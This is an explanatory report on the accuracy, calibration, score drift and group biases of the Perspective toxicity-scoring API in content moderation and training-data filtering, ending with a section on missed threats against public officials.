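Using one threshold for every attribute means treating a missed swear word and a missed threat as equally serious. Perspective lets customers set a separate threshold for each attribute. According to the guide to the Perspective plug-in for Discourse, a widely used forum program, a threshold of 0.9 for toxicity produces fewer flags and fewer wrong actions. For severe toxicity, 0.7 is reasonable, according to the guide, because that attribute is less sensitive to friendly swearing.

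A site can choose its thresholds by weighing how much it minds a missed comment against how much it minds a wrong flag. If it would rather review 19 harmless comments than miss one threat, it should flag a comment when the probability of a threat exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + 19), or 0.05. If it minds a missed swear word only a quarter as much as a wrong flag, the threshold for profanity is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.25), or 0.8.

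Each extra attribute can only add flags. If six attributes each wrongly flag 1 per cent of harmless comments, together they wrongly flag between 1 and 6 per cent, depending on how much their flags overlap. Using more attributes doesn't guarantee good recall. The German test used all six and still missed 98 per cent of the hateful comments at a threshold of 0.8.

Most of the extra work is setting the thresholds. Each attribute needs its own calibration curve, and so its own labelled examples, which are hard to find for threats. If threats were as rare on a site as in Jigsaw's public comments, someone would have to read about 58,000 random comments to find 50 of them. Sampling evenly across the threat scores would be faster, but it would find few of the threats that score near zero.

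Lowering the threshold for threats would mainly help catch open ones. At a threshold of 0.7, Perspective flagged veiled threats in the ThreatCore dataset no more often than non-threatening texts. If the scores overlap as much at lower values, a threshold of 0.05 would send moderators about the same share of harmless comments as of veiled threats.

### Sending the middle band to reviewers

A site can also use two thresholds. Software removes comments that score above the upper one, publishes those that score below the lower one and sends the rest to a reviewer. The best thresholds depend on R, the cost of a review. Let p be the probability that a comment is abusive, M the loss from publishing an abusive comment and W the loss from removing an acceptable one. If reviewers always decide correctly, a review costs less than the expected loss from publishing the comment unread when p > R ÷ M, and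 less than the expected loss from removing it unread when p < 1 − R ÷ W.

Suppose a site assigns a penalty of 1 to each human review, 5 to each missed abusive comment and 10 to each wrong removal. It should then send every comment with a probability of abuse between 0.2 and 0.9 to a reviewer. With no reviewers, it would use a single removal threshold of 10 ÷ 15, or about 0.67. If the penalty for a review rose to 3, the review range would shrink to between 0.6 and 0.7, and reviewers would see very few comments.

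The German test gives an idea of the workload.

| Highest score | Comments | Hateful | Comments read for each hateful one found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | 7 | 6 | 1.2 |
| From 0.5 to 0.8 | 149 | 85 | 1.8 |
| From 0.38 to 0.5 | 185 | 63 | 2.9 |
| Below 0.38 | 1,251 | 175 | 7.1 |

If reviewers read every comment scoring between 0.38 and 0.8, they would see 334 comments, about a fifth of the total, of which 148 were hateful. If the reviewers made no mistakes, the newspaper would remove 154 hateful comments and one harmless one. Recall would be 47 per cent, the same as with a single threshold of 0.38, but reviewers would keep 186 of the 187 harmless comments that the single threshold would remove. On a site with 10,000 comments a day and the same mix of scores, reviewers would have about 2,100 to read. At half a minute each, that is more than 17 hours of work a day.

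Real reviewers make mistakes. Hartmann and colleagues warn in the audit that moderators may trust the tool too much and confirm its output. Reviewers may also lack the information to decide. When four experienced annotators reread 91 of the German comments, they marked between 18 and 45 as lacking enough context for a judgement. A reviewer therefore needs to see the conversation as well as the comment, which slows each review.

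The band also misses harmful comments that the tool scores low. Vasserman told VentureBeat that very low and very high scores indicate high confidence, while middle scores indicate low confidence. By that reading, the 0.116 that Perspective gave the polite blackmail in an earlier test by researchers indicated high confidence that the message was harmless. That score is below Jigsaw's suggested band of 0.3 to 0.7, so the band would not have brought the message to anyone's attention.

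A site can estimate how much hateful content it misses by having someone read a random sample of low-scoring comments. In the German set, a random sample of 100 comments scoring below 0.38 would have contained about 14 hateful ones.

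## Does precision measured in a test hold on a real platform?

Precision is usually lower on a real platform than in a test, because it depends on how much of the text is abusive, and test sets contain far more abuse than real platforms do. In the 2025 audit of five services, Perspective flagged 24.6 per cent of ToxiGen's hateful sentences and 1.2 per cent of the harmless ones. Half of the sentences were hateful, so about 95 per cent of its flags were correct. At the same rates, on a site where one text in a hundred is abusive, only 17 per cent of its flags would be correct.

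### The effect of prevalence

Call recall r, the false positive rate f and prevalence π. A share π of all texts is abusive and the tool flags r of that share, so correct flags make up r × π of all texts. The harmless share is 1 − π and the tool flags f of it, so wrong flags make up f × (1 − π). The formula for precision is therefore

precision = r × π ÷ [r × π + f × (1 − π)]

The table applies this to 10,000 texts, using Perspective's rates on ToxiGen.

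| Abusive share of texts | Abusive texts flagged | Abusive texts missed | Harmless texts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,230 | 3,770 | 60 | 95% |
| 10% | 246 | 754 | 108 | 69% |
| 5% | 123 | 377 | 114 | 52% |
| 1% | 25 | 75 | 119 | 17% |
| 0.1% | 2 | 8 | 120 | 2% |

Recall is about 25 per cent in every row. Precision falls because there is less abuse to find, while the number of wrong flags at most doubles.

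A quicker way to get the same result is to divide recall by the false positive rate and multiply by the ratio of abusive to harmless texts. For ToxiGen, the first step gives 20.5, so at a prevalence of 1 per cent the result is 20.5 × 1/99, or about one correct flag for every five wrong ones. On Civil Comments, Perspective's recall was three times as high, but it wrongly flagged nearly three times as large a share of the harmless comments, so its precision at 1 per cent prevalence would be only about 20 per cent. To reach a precision of 95 per cent at that prevalence with its ToxiGen recall, Perspective could wrongly flag only about 13 of every 100,000 harmless texts, instead of 1,200.

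Precision can also vary within a single site. If a harassment campaign raises the abusive share of one thread to 20 per cent, the same error rates give a precision of 84 per cent, and moderators may think the tool has improved. AUC doesn't change with prevalence, so the AUC figures Jigsaw published don't show these shifts in precision.

These calculations assume that the two error rates stay the same outside the test, but they may not. ToxiGen's harmless sentences mention the same groups as its hateful ones, which makes the two easy to confuse. Most ordinary posts are about everyday subjects such as food or football, so a tool should wrongly flag a smaller share of them. If Perspective wrongly flagged only 0.12 per cent of ordinary posts, its precision at 1 per cent prevalence would be 67 per cent.

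A site with human reviewers can measure its own precision by calculating the share of flags they uphold. Measuring recall takes much more work. At 1 per cent prevalence and with the ToxiGen rates, fewer than one in a hundred unflagged comments would be abusive, so staff would have to read about 6,500 of them to find 50 misses.

### A day of ordinary tweets

Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HateDay*, tested detectors on tweets not selected for being hateful or difficult. They started from a collection of all tweets posted in 24 hours in September 2022, about 375 million. After removing retweets, they drew 20,000 at random for each of eight languages and for each of four countries where people tweet mainly in English. The collection captured each tweet ten minutes after it was posted, so Twitter had little time to delete any.

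Three annotators labelled each of the 240,000 tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral, and the majority decided the label. On average, 0.7 per cent were hateful, ranging from 0.2 per cent in Kenya to 1.7 per cent in India. Offensive tweets that were not hateful were 2.5 to 19 times as common.

The researchers reported average precision, the area under a curve that plots precision against recall, instead of choosing a threshold. Average precision is the mean of the precision values at each hateful tweet when all the tweets are ranked by score. If the only two hateful tweets rank first and fourth, precision is 1 at the first and 2 ÷ 4 at the fourth, so average precision is 0.75. A random ranking scores about the same as the prevalence of hateful tweets, here less than 1 per cent on average.

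They used Perspective's identity attack score and compared it with hate speech detectors that other researchers had published on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. They took up to five of the most downloaded detectors for each language or country. The table gives average precision in per cent.

| Sample | Perspective, academic datasets | Perspective, HateDay | Best open detector, HateDay |
|---|---|---|---|
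| Arabic | 18.7 | 10.2 | 5.8 |
| English | 58.9 | 10.1 | 9.0 |
| French | 40.1 | 37.7 | 16.0 |
| German | 53.6 | 18.8 | 19.3 |
| Indonesian | 65.5 | 11.1 | 3.5 |
| Portuguese | 30.9 | 14.5 | 3.1 |
| Spanish | 50.9 | 34.1 | 11.6 |
| Turkish (not supported by Perspective) | 31.4 | 6.5 | 1.9 |
| United States | 58.9 | 12.3 | 9.8 |
| India | 61.9 | 42.9 | 7.8 |
| Nigeria | 44.1 | 8.6 | 30.9 |
| Kenya | 31.6 | 9.1 | none found |

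Perspective did worse on random tweets than on academic datasets in all twelve samples. In English, its average precision was 95.1 per cent on HateCheck's short test sentences, 58.9 per cent on the academic datasets and 10.1 per cent on the random tweets.

Part of this fall occurs because average precision drops when hate is rarer, even if a detector's error rates stay the same. The study doesn't separate this effect from a real loss of accuracy. It may also help explain why India, which had the most hate, has the highest figure. Tonneau and colleagues put more weight on the kind of hate in each sample. In India, 41 per cent of it was religious, mostly against Muslims, and academic datasets cover religious hate well. They contain much less political hate, which is common on Twitter in English and German. Across the twelve samples, detection was better where the targets of real hate more closely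 matched the targets researchers had studied (a correlation of 0.76).

The results also depend on how hate speech is defined. HateDay includes attacks on political groups, such as calling Green politicians or voters vermin. These make up 66 per cent of the hate in the German sample, and Jigsaw's definition of an identity attack doesn't clearly cover them. Of the 50 tweets that the best model in each sample scored highest, about a third were offensive but not hateful. HateDay counts these as wrong flags, but a site that bans insults would count them as correct. The figures for single countries are also rough. The Kenyan sample, for example, contained only 31 hateful tweets.

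Perspective still beat the best open detector in nine of the eleven samples that had one. Earlier tests on academic datasets had ranked it below academic models. Tonneau and colleagues attribute the difference to Jigsaw's aim to build a model that works on unfamiliar text. In German, Perspective lost by half a point. In Nigeria it lost badly, but the winning detector was trained using a definition that had also shaped HateDay's annotation guidelines. Two general-purpose language models, Llama 3.1 and Aya 23, scored below Perspective in every sample. The researchers tested only small versions, with eight billion parameters, and used a single prompt, so the result is a poor guide to how language models perform in 2026.

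No model achieved both precision and recall above 50 per cent in any sample, and Tonneau and colleagues conclude that such detectors make too many errors to remove posts automatically. They calculate that reviewers who read the 1 per cent of tweets the best model scored highest would find only 20 to 40 per cent of the hate in most samples. To find more than 80 per cent, reviewers would have to read at least 10 per cent of all tweets, or 5.1 million a day in English. At half a minute per tweet, that would take more than 5,000 people a full working day.

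The 1 per cent figure also allows a rough check on the prevalence formula. At the average prevalence, a sample of 20,000 contains 140 hateful tweets, and reviewers would find between 28 and 56 of them among the 200 they read, a precision of 14 to 28 per cent. The formula predicts 13 per cent at this prevalence with the ToxiGen rates for Perspective, which was the best model in ten of the twelve samples. Ordinary tweets seem somewhat easier to classify than ToxiGen's sentences, but hate is so rare that precision is still low.

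All of this comes from one day on one platform. Twitter itself could also draw on user reports and account histories, which might help it find more of the hate for the same amount of reading.

### What a score of 0.9 means

Low prevalence also changes how to read a single score. Jigsaw told VentureBeat that its scores are probabilities, which seems to conflict with how it normalised them. Hartmann and colleagues, citing a 2017 Jigsaw document, report that it used a dataset that was half toxic. According to Vidgen and colleagues, Jigsaw used isotonic regression, which fits a rising, stepped curve to convert a model's raw output into observed frequencies. Jigsaw didn't publish the full details.

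These accounts are compatible if the scores are accurate probabilities for a half-toxic dataset. In such a dataset, there would be nine toxic comments with a score of 0.9 for every harmless one. On a site where 1 per cent of comments are toxic, there are 99 harmless comments for each toxic one, so the ratio at that score falls from 9 to 9 ÷ 99. That is one toxic comment for every eleven harmless ones, or about 8 per cent. For a score s and a prevalence π, the corrected probability is

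p = s × π ÷ [s × π + (1 − s) × (1 − π)]

With s = 0.9 and π = 0.01, this gives 0.009 ÷ (0.009 + 0.099), or 0.083.

| Score | Probability if 10% of comments are toxic | Probability if 1% are toxic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 21% | 2% |
| 0.8 | 31% | 4% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 50% |

The correction assumes that the scores are calibrated on balanced data and that the site's toxic and harmless comments resemble those in Jigsaw's dataset, with only the proportion of toxic comments differing. It applies only to comments with exactly the given score. A threshold of 0.9 also flags comments with higher scores, so its precision would be higher than 8 per cent.

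A site that uses the cost rule needs the corrected probability. If the site considers a miss four times as bad as a wrong flag, its threshold is a real probability of 0.2. At 1 per cent prevalence, that corresponds to a score of about 0.96.

The British election tweets suggest that the formula probably overcorrects. Tweets that scored 0.7 had a real probability of about 0.2 of being toxic, which is what the formula predicts if 10 per cent of the full collection was toxic. The true share was probably lower. Vidgen and colleagues drew a sample of 1,000 tweets evenly across the scores, and individual annotators marked between 12 and 103 of them as toxic. The full collection almost certainly contained a smaller share of high-scoring tweets than this sample. With a lower toxic share, the formula would predict a probability below 0.2. Normalisation on balanced data can still explain why the scores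 were too high, but labelling a sample of the site's own comments is safer than relying on the formula.

A site that publishes in several languages would need to do this for each one. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023), in *Toxic Bias*, scored German tweets about Covid-19 vaccines, then machine-translated them into English and scored them again. The median toxicity score was 0.132 in German and 0.012 in English. The scores of Italian tweets hardly changed when the researchers translated them with the same software, so the German drop probably isn't just a result of translation softening insults. On average, a site would moderate four times as many tweets in the original German as in translation.

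### When the model changes

Even a carefully calibrated threshold can go out of date when providers update their models. Jigsaw numbered some of its releases, and Rieder and Skop mention a sixth version of the toxicity model from August 2018. But customers couldn't request scores from an older version, and Jigsaw told its announcement group that it couldn't notify them of every update.

*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured how far Perspective's scores had moved. It used RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of about 100,000 sentences from web pages, which researchers use to test whether language models produce toxic text. The dataset's creators had scored the sentences with Perspective by September 2020, chosen 25,000 from each quarter of the scale, and split each sentence into a prompt and a continuation.

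When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same prompts in February 2023, the number with a toxicity score above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676. They report a net fall of 49 per cent, although these counts give 46 per cent. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic.

Many of the changes corrected mistakes. The score for a prompt about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, dropped from 0.87 to 0.01, while the score for one containing a strong swear word rose from 0.11 to 0.89. The study had no human labels for the prompts, so it can't show whether the newer model missed more abuse overall.

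A site that had tuned its threshold to the old scores would have had a problem either way. In 2020, 25,000 of the full sentences scored 0.75 or more, and in 2023 only 5,228 did. With similar text and a threshold of 0.75, the site would have flagged about a fifth as much as before, with no change in its settings. To flag as many sentences as in 2020, it would have had to lower the threshold to about 0.5. Its moderators would have seen only a shorter queue, and might have mistaken the change in scoring for a drop in abuse.

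Ordinary comments probably shifted less than these sentences. A set chosen for its high scores will include many sentences that the old model scored too high, and a new model would lower some of those scores even if it scored typical comments the same way.

Threat scores changed more than scores for any other attribute. Turning the old distribution of threat scores into the new one would require moving each score by an average of 0.189, compared with 0.097 for toxicity. Thresholds and error rates from 2020 are therefore an especially poor guide to how later versions handled threats. Jigsaw's normalisation doesn't solve this, because adjusting scores on one dataset doesn't guarantee that they stay stable on other text.

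The updates also distorted comparisons between language models, since a new model could look safer than an older one simply because researchers had scored it later. According to a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, GPT-3's expected maximum toxicity for toxic prompts fell from 0.75 to 0.62 when the same text was rescored. This measure is the highest score among 25 continuations of a prompt, averaged over many prompts. In HELM, a regularly updated comparison of 37 language models, rescoring moved one OpenAI model from 35th least toxic to 23rd.

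Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that anyone making such comparisons rescore the same texts whenever they add a model. A site could likewise rescore a few hundred labelled comments periodically and reconsider its threshold when the scores change. Without that check, moderation at a newspaper that kept Coral's default threshold of 0.8 could become stricter or looser whenever Jigsaw changed the model.

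Once Perspective closes, nobody will be able to rescore a text with any version of it. Hartmann and colleagues have released its scores for 5.9 million snippets from 77 datasets, so later researchers can compare new tools with those scores, but not with the versions most earlier studies used.

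## What harmless speech is wrongly flagged, and who pays for it?

A tool that wrongly flags few texts overall can still wrongly flag a large share of a small group's texts, because those texts hardly affect the average. For *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on about 100,000 labelled tweets. It wrongly called 6.6 per cent of tweets abusive. The rate was 26 per cent for tweets in African-American English, which is common among Black Americans, and 4.5 per cent for tweets in the English typical of white Americans. If the test had contained only these two varieties, about a tenth of the harmless tweets would have been in African-American English, and they would have received almost two fifths of the wrong flags.

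Perspective also makes more errors on some kinds of text than on others. Researchers have found high scores for harmless texts that name minority groups, use African-American English or reclaimed slurs, quote hate to condemn it, or swear in a friendly way. German text has scored higher than the same text in English.

### Naming a group

In 2018, Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw reported that Perspective gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man". They called this "false positive bias", according to *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019).

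Google attributes the problem to a shortage of harmless comments about identity groups in the training data. Jigsaw had checked its raters' labels, and the model did well on the test data, but users then noticed that comments naming a race, religion or gender scored too high. A second audit found that most such comments in the training data were toxic. The labels were correct, but the model had learned to associate the names themselves with abuse.

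Jigsaw published this failure and then ran a public competition on it, which Hartmann and colleagues call rare among commercial providers, but the problem persisted. AlgorithmWatch tested 198 phrases in English, French and German for *Automated moderation tool from Google rates People of Color and gays as "toxic"*. Phrases whose writer identified as Black or gay were much more likely to get high toxicity scores than the same phrases with other adjectives. Google had set up a way to report wrong scores, but it did not answer AlgorithmWatch's detailed questions.

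The HateCheck test of December 2020 gives some idea of what Jigsaw's work achieved. At a threshold of 0.5, Perspective's identity attack score wrongly flagged 16 per cent of neutral sentences that named a group and 46 per cent of positive ones, such as "I love [group]". Two academic models that Röttger and colleagues trained on tweets flagged 79 and 41 per cent of the neutral sentences. Perspective was about 80 per cent accurate for each of the seven groups in the test, while one academic model's accuracy ranged from 35 per cent for women to 74 per cent for gay people. Jigsaw's work may explain these differences, but the models also had different training data.

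Later tests still found bias. In the 2025 audit, the word "gay" raised the scores given by all five services, including Perspective. None of these tests compared scores for the same sentences before and after Jigsaw's changes, so they can't show how much the changes helped.

### African-American English

Part of the bias against African-American English comes from the people who label the data. Sap and colleagues asked crowdworkers whether tweets could offend anyone, scoring "no" as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1. Tweets in African-American English averaged 0.55. The average fell to 0.44 when the instructions pointed out the dialect or the writer's likely race.

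They also scored tweets with Perspective in December 2018. In the two datasets they used for training, which contain many offensive tweets, toxicity scores rose with the estimated chance that a tweet was in African-American English (correlations of 0.31 and 0.45). In random tweets from two broader collections, the correlations with dialect and with the writer's race were only about 0.05. The bias may therefore mostly affect tweets with words that can be offensive. But a correlation is also bound to be small when few tweets are in the dialect or few are toxic.

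Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, found that the bias had persisted. They counted how often tweets, YouTube film reviews and recorded interviews used expressions from a dictionary of African-American English. In all three, texts with more of these expressions got higher Perspective scores, even after the researchers controlled for swearing and other language features. The top-scoring fifth of tweets without such expressions scored at least 0.25, compared with at least about 0.55 for the top fifth of tweets with one or more.

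Nobody had labelled these texts for toxicity, so the study can show higher scores but not wrong flags. Spelling alone could raise a score, from 0.04 for "I can't forget you" to 0.24 for "Cant fuhgit you".

### Reclaimed slurs, quoted hate and friendly swearing

Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) scored tweets by well-known American drag queens, and many of these accounts got higher toxicity scores than white nationalists' accounts did. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reports that the three researchers saw the drag queens' insults as "mock impoliteness", which helps people cope with hostility. The scores show that a white nationalist who avoids rude words can score lower than friends teasing each other, but because they cover whole accounts, they don't show how many tweets a site would have removed.

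In HateCheck's tests, Perspective wrongly flagged 58 of 81 harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs, including all 51 that used the N-word or one of two anti-gay slurs. It flagged only 3 of the 15 sentences with "queer", perhaps because its training data contained more harmless uses of that word.

Perspective also flagged 146 of HateCheck's 173 sentences that quoted hate in order to condemn it, and 115 of 141 that condemned it without quoting it directly. Before writing the test, Röttger and colleagues interviewed staff at organisations that deal with online hate, and one interviewee complained that systems flag people who quote abuse to condemn it. HateCheck's sentences are short and deliberately difficult, so these rates are probably higher than on a real site. But Perspective also wrongly flagged replies opposing hate in the 2025 audit.

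Whether Perspective flags friendly swearing depends heavily on which attribute is used. HateCheck used the identity attack score, which wrongly flagged only 2 of 100 harmless sentences with swear words. In the test by Piedras and colleagues, the toxicity score flagged all 18 harmless sentences with swear words.

Surge AI, a data-labelling company, ran a larger test on real social media posts. Its staff collected 500 friendly posts with swear words and 500 hostile ones. Perspective gave toxicity scores above 0.9 to 87 per cent of the hostile posts, but also to 61 per cent of the friendly ones. Jigsaw had told raters not to mark positive swearing as toxic, but that instruction alone didn't prevent the error. Surge AI's page is undated, and the pages about later versions of Perspective don't report repeating the test.

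### German text

Nogara and colleagues compared German vaccine tweets with their English translations. A site with a threshold of 0.7 would have removed about ten times as many tweets in German as in English. German summaries of Wikipedia articles also scored higher than English ones, so the difference wasn't limited to angry debates about vaccines.

The cause seems to be a fault in the model. In a random sample of tweets from German-speaking countries, ten exact scores made up more than 10 per cent of all results, while scores in other languages were spread smoothly. The researchers checked whether letters such as "ä" or particular words caused the repeated scores, and neither did.

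A large ratio can still mean few removals. In the German newspaper test, a threshold of 0.8 produced only one wrong flag. The bias is a more obvious problem for researchers who compare countries. One study, cited by Nogara and colleagues, used Perspective to compare Telegram messages about the QAnon conspiracy theory and found the German ones more toxic than the English ones, but some of that difference may have come from the tool.

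### How one cause can produce both errors

Sabadin and colleagues argue that systems both flag harmless messages and miss abuse because they judge a message by its words instead of by what it does. A model that associates slurs and the names of groups with abuse will flag harmless texts that contain them. It will also miss a threat made of ordinary words, because nothing in the text raises the score.

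Five openly available systems were tested on two sets of sentences from HateCheck. One set had 973 harmless sentences that resemble hate speech, such as those with reclaimed slurs, quoted hate or plain mentions of groups. The other had 140 hateful sentences without slurs, swear words or open insults. Perspective wasn't one of the five, but its results on the same sentences can be calculated from figures that Röttger and colleagues published.

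| System | Harmless look-alikes flagged | Implicit hate missed |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 53% | 61% |
| Toxicity classifier | 52% | 42% |
| Qwen3Guard, small version | 41% | 15% |
| Qwen3Guard, larger version | 26% | 9% |
| PolyGuard | 61% | 1% |
| Perspective, December 2020 | 58% | 15% |

Perspective missed only 15 per cent of the implicit hate in HateCheck, compared with 75 per cent on ToxiGen in the 2025 audit. One likely reason is that HateCheck's sentences are blunt and name the group, as in a statement that immigrants belong in a zoo. A model that reacts to the group's name will catch such sentences but also flag harmless ones that mention the group. The keyword list, for example, caught implicit hate largely through words such as "gay" and "black", which also caused its wrong flags.

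Piedras and colleagues found both errors in a single set of sentences, although they had written most of the toxic ones to fool Perspective.

Better models can reduce both errors. The larger version of Qwen3Guard flagged fewer harmless sentences than the smaller one and missed less hate. But Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard are designed to judge requests to chatbots, so the test may underrate them. Two of the three researchers work for a company that builds safety systems, and they acknowledge they haven't tested whether a system that recognises harmful behaviour would do better.

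Counting only wrong flags can make a poor system look fair. Because the keyword list matched very few Arabic words, it flagged only 4 per cent of the harmless Arabic sentences, far fewer than in English, but it also missed all of the implicit hate. Reliance on words does not explain every error, since Nogara and colleagues found no words that accounted for the odd German scores.

### When a higher threshold doesn't help

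Raising the threshold prevents only some of these wrong flags. The table gives toxicity scores for harmless texts and for similar texts without the feature that raised the score.

| Harmless text | Score | Similar text | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" | 0.32 | The same sentence with "French man" | 0.03 |
| "You're black" | 0.43 | "You're white" | 0.25 |
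| A German comment whose writer says he is a gay man | 0.71 | The same comment in English | 0.30 |
| Praise for an album, with two swear words | 0.93 | Similar praise without swearing | 0.25 |
| "I saw his ass yesterday" | 0.95 | "I saw him yesterday" | 0.06 |

The first two sentences in the table would not be flagged at any threshold in Jigsaw's recommended range of 0.7 to 0.9. Resende and colleagues similarly suggest that the bias against African-American English may matter little at high thresholds. That can be true of texts without swear words or slurs, but the last two sentences would still be flagged at 0.9.

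In Surge AI's figures, even a threshold of 0.9 flags 61% of friendly posts that contain swearing, along with 87% of hostile posts. With equal numbers of each, precision would be 0.59. One fan's post about the return of a favourite singer scored 0.98. A site could let it through only by raising the threshold above that, and would then miss even more abuse.

### Removed posts and self-censorship

A wrong flag can delay a writer's post or get it removed. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) warns that dialect bias leads systems to suppress Black authors' speech more often than other people's. Human review won't catch every error, because moderators who don't know the dialect may agree with the tool, much as the crowdworkers did before they learned who had probably written the tweets. Sites also silence people who are trying to oppose hate when they remove replies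 that quote it.

Warnings can make people change harmless comments. Some users who edited their comments in Jigsaw's study with McClatchy may have had nothing to correct. Xu, Pathak and colleagues argue in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) that biased language software could push speakers of African-American English to switch to a more standard English or stop using the software. They did not measure how often this happens.

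### What filtering removes from language models

Developers have also used Perspective to remove toxic text from language models' training data. Hartmann and colleagues found 29 papers that used it this way. If the tool wrongly flags text in a dialect, the model is trained on less of that dialect and becomes worse at processing and writing it.

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) measured this effect at DeepMind in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*. They trained versions of a 1.4-billion-parameter model on web pages, after removing pages that scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05 for toxicity. The strictest filter left only 22 per cent of the pages, but it made the model less toxic. When the researchers gave the model a toxic opening and had it write 25 continuations, the chance that at least one scored above 0.5 fell from 87 to 41 per cent.

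To measure the cost, they used the model's loss, which is higher when the model is worse at predicting a text:

loss = −(average of log p)

A language model's loss is higher when it gives a lower probability to the word or word fragment that actually came next. Filtering increased the loss on every kind of text compared, but most for marginalised groups. The unfiltered model predicted sentences about male and female actors equally well, while the filtered models did worse on those about women. Among ethnic groups, the loss increased most on text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best.

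The unfiltered model already had a loss of 5.53 on tweets in African-American English and 4.77 on tweets in white-aligned English. It therefore typically gave the correct next piece of text less than half as much probability in African-American English (e to the power of −0.76 is 0.47). Filtering widened the gap, but these filters were much stricter than Jigsaw advised for this purpose, so the study doesn't show how much harm a filter at the recommended thresholds would do.

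Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern without using Perspective as a filter. They made the language model GPT-2 less toxic with several methods that relied on Jigsaw's labelled Civil Comments data. One method multiplied the model's perplexity, another measure of how badly it predicts text, by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minority groups. Crowdworkers also rated the altered models' continuations worse when the opening was in African-American English. Both studies used models that are very small by 2026 standards, so their figures may not apply to current ones.

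Checking the filtered model with Perspective can hide the damage. Welbl and colleagues prompted their most strictly filtered model with the openings of tweets in both varieties of English. Perspective scored at least one continuation as toxic for 22 per cent of the openings in African-American English and 14 per cent of the others. Human raters found no clear difference in a sample of the continuations. A developer who trusted the scores might have filtered the training data even more strictly and removed still more of the dialect.

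## Who is harmed when abuse is missed?

When a tool misses a threat, the message reaches its target, who has to decide how seriously to take it. Missed abuse also misleads researchers who use the tool to count abuse, because their totals leave out whatever the tool can't detect. Both problems are hard to notice because moderators mostly read the texts the tool flags.

### Threats against public officials

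A New York Times investigation, quoted in Political Wire's *Elected Officials Report Surge in Death Threats* (2026), found thousands of violent threats against elected officials in the United States between 2024 and August 2026. Officials told the paper that the problem was getting worse.

*Tick tock traitor* (Doctor, Keneally and Zoschak, 2026), a report for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a group that studies extremism, counted violent posts about 26 prominent American officials. It separated explicit threats from implicit ones, such as a post that celebrates the 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk and adds that Donald Trump and his cabinet "should see the same". A third category covers dehumanising language and wishes for someone's death. The report excluded calls to "get rid of" an official, which could mean voting them out.

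The researchers searched X, Reddit, Bluesky, YouTube and online forums for posts from October 2021 to September 2025 that had officials' names near violent keywords. They drew a random 5 per cent of the roughly 16 million results. Two OpenAI language models, the second using stricter criteria, filtered these 800,000 posts down to about 12,500 violent ones. A model then identified whom each post threatened, and about 8,500 targeted the chosen officials. Multiplying by 20 gives the study's estimate of at least 170,000 such posts. Between the first and last years of the study, the number of these posts rose by 241 per cent, while posts about unrelated topics such as pizza and puppies rose by 6 per cent.

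The study doesn't report how many of the posts were veiled threats, and its keyword method would have missed many of them. The phrase "tick tock traitor", for example, contains no openly violent word. Doctor and colleagues acknowledge that their keywords probably missed coded language and euphemisms.

Some of the posts that stayed online were overt, including a death threat against Joe Biden and Donald Trump that later led to a shootout with law enforcement. The study doesn't cover the platforms' moderation tools, so it can't show whether a scoring tool had missed that post.

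Threats also appear in comments under news articles, where many of Perspective's customers use the tool. CBS News' *Inside the surge of threats against public officials* describes a Minnesota man charged over 15 such comments, posted in eight days under names that alluded to mass shootings. One demanded that a judge's life be "ENDED". He pleaded not guilty, and his lawyer argues that the comments were protected speech.

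Some threats need almost no text. About two dozen federal judges have reported receiving pizzas they hadn't ordered, sent in the name of Daniel Anderl, a judge's son whom a gunman killed at the family's home. A judge who knew about the killing would understand the threat at once, but a toxicity scoring tool applied to the delivery slip would have only a name to score.

Few threats lead to charges. Simi, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Threats to Public Officials*, counted 824 federal cases since 2013, including 104 in 2024 and a record 133 in 2025. They attribute the rise to both more threats and a stronger response from federal authorities. The U.S. Capitol Police's *USCP Threat Assessment Cases for 2025* (2026) reports 14,938 investigations of concerning statements, behaviour and messages aimed at Congress, its staff and their families, or the Capitol, up from 9,474 in 2024,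 though officials were also reporting more of what they received. CBS News counted only 21 prosecutions in 2025 that involved threats to members of Congress.

### Do threats predict violence?

Most people who make threats never attack anyone, and most attackers don't warn their target. *Approaching and Attacking Public Figures* (Meloy, 2011) discusses a US Secret Service study of people who had attacked public figures or come close to it. Only 7 per cent had directly threatened the target or told the police of their intention. A tool that caught every direct threat would have warned of few of these cases.

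However, 63 per cent of the attackers had made threats about the target, counting indirect and conditional ones. Veiled remarks may therefore be a more common warning sign than open threats, but the study started with attackers, so it can't show how many people make such remarks and never attack. It also dates from the 1990s, before social media.

Because attacks are so rare, researchers often study whether people who make threats later try to get close to their target. Meloy lists five studies in which between 21 and 41 per cent of those who had made direct threats did so. He warns against treating a threat as harmless just because people who make threats are, on average, less likely to approach. But these percentages don't apply to everyone who posts a threat online. In one of the studies, for example, researchers chose 43 people who had pursued a member of Congress and compared them with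 43 who had not, so their selection fixed the share who had approached at half.

*Threats to public figures and association with approach* (James, Farnham and colleagues, 2022) suggests that the link between threatening a public figure and later approaching them depends on the sender's motive. Earlier studies had found links ranging from negative to positive. In the paper's 126 cases, some kinds of threat were linked to a later approach if the person had a grievance, but not if the person wanted a relationship with the target. The link disappeared when the researchers analysed all the motives together. A moderator who sees one anonymous comment will rarely know the sender's motive.

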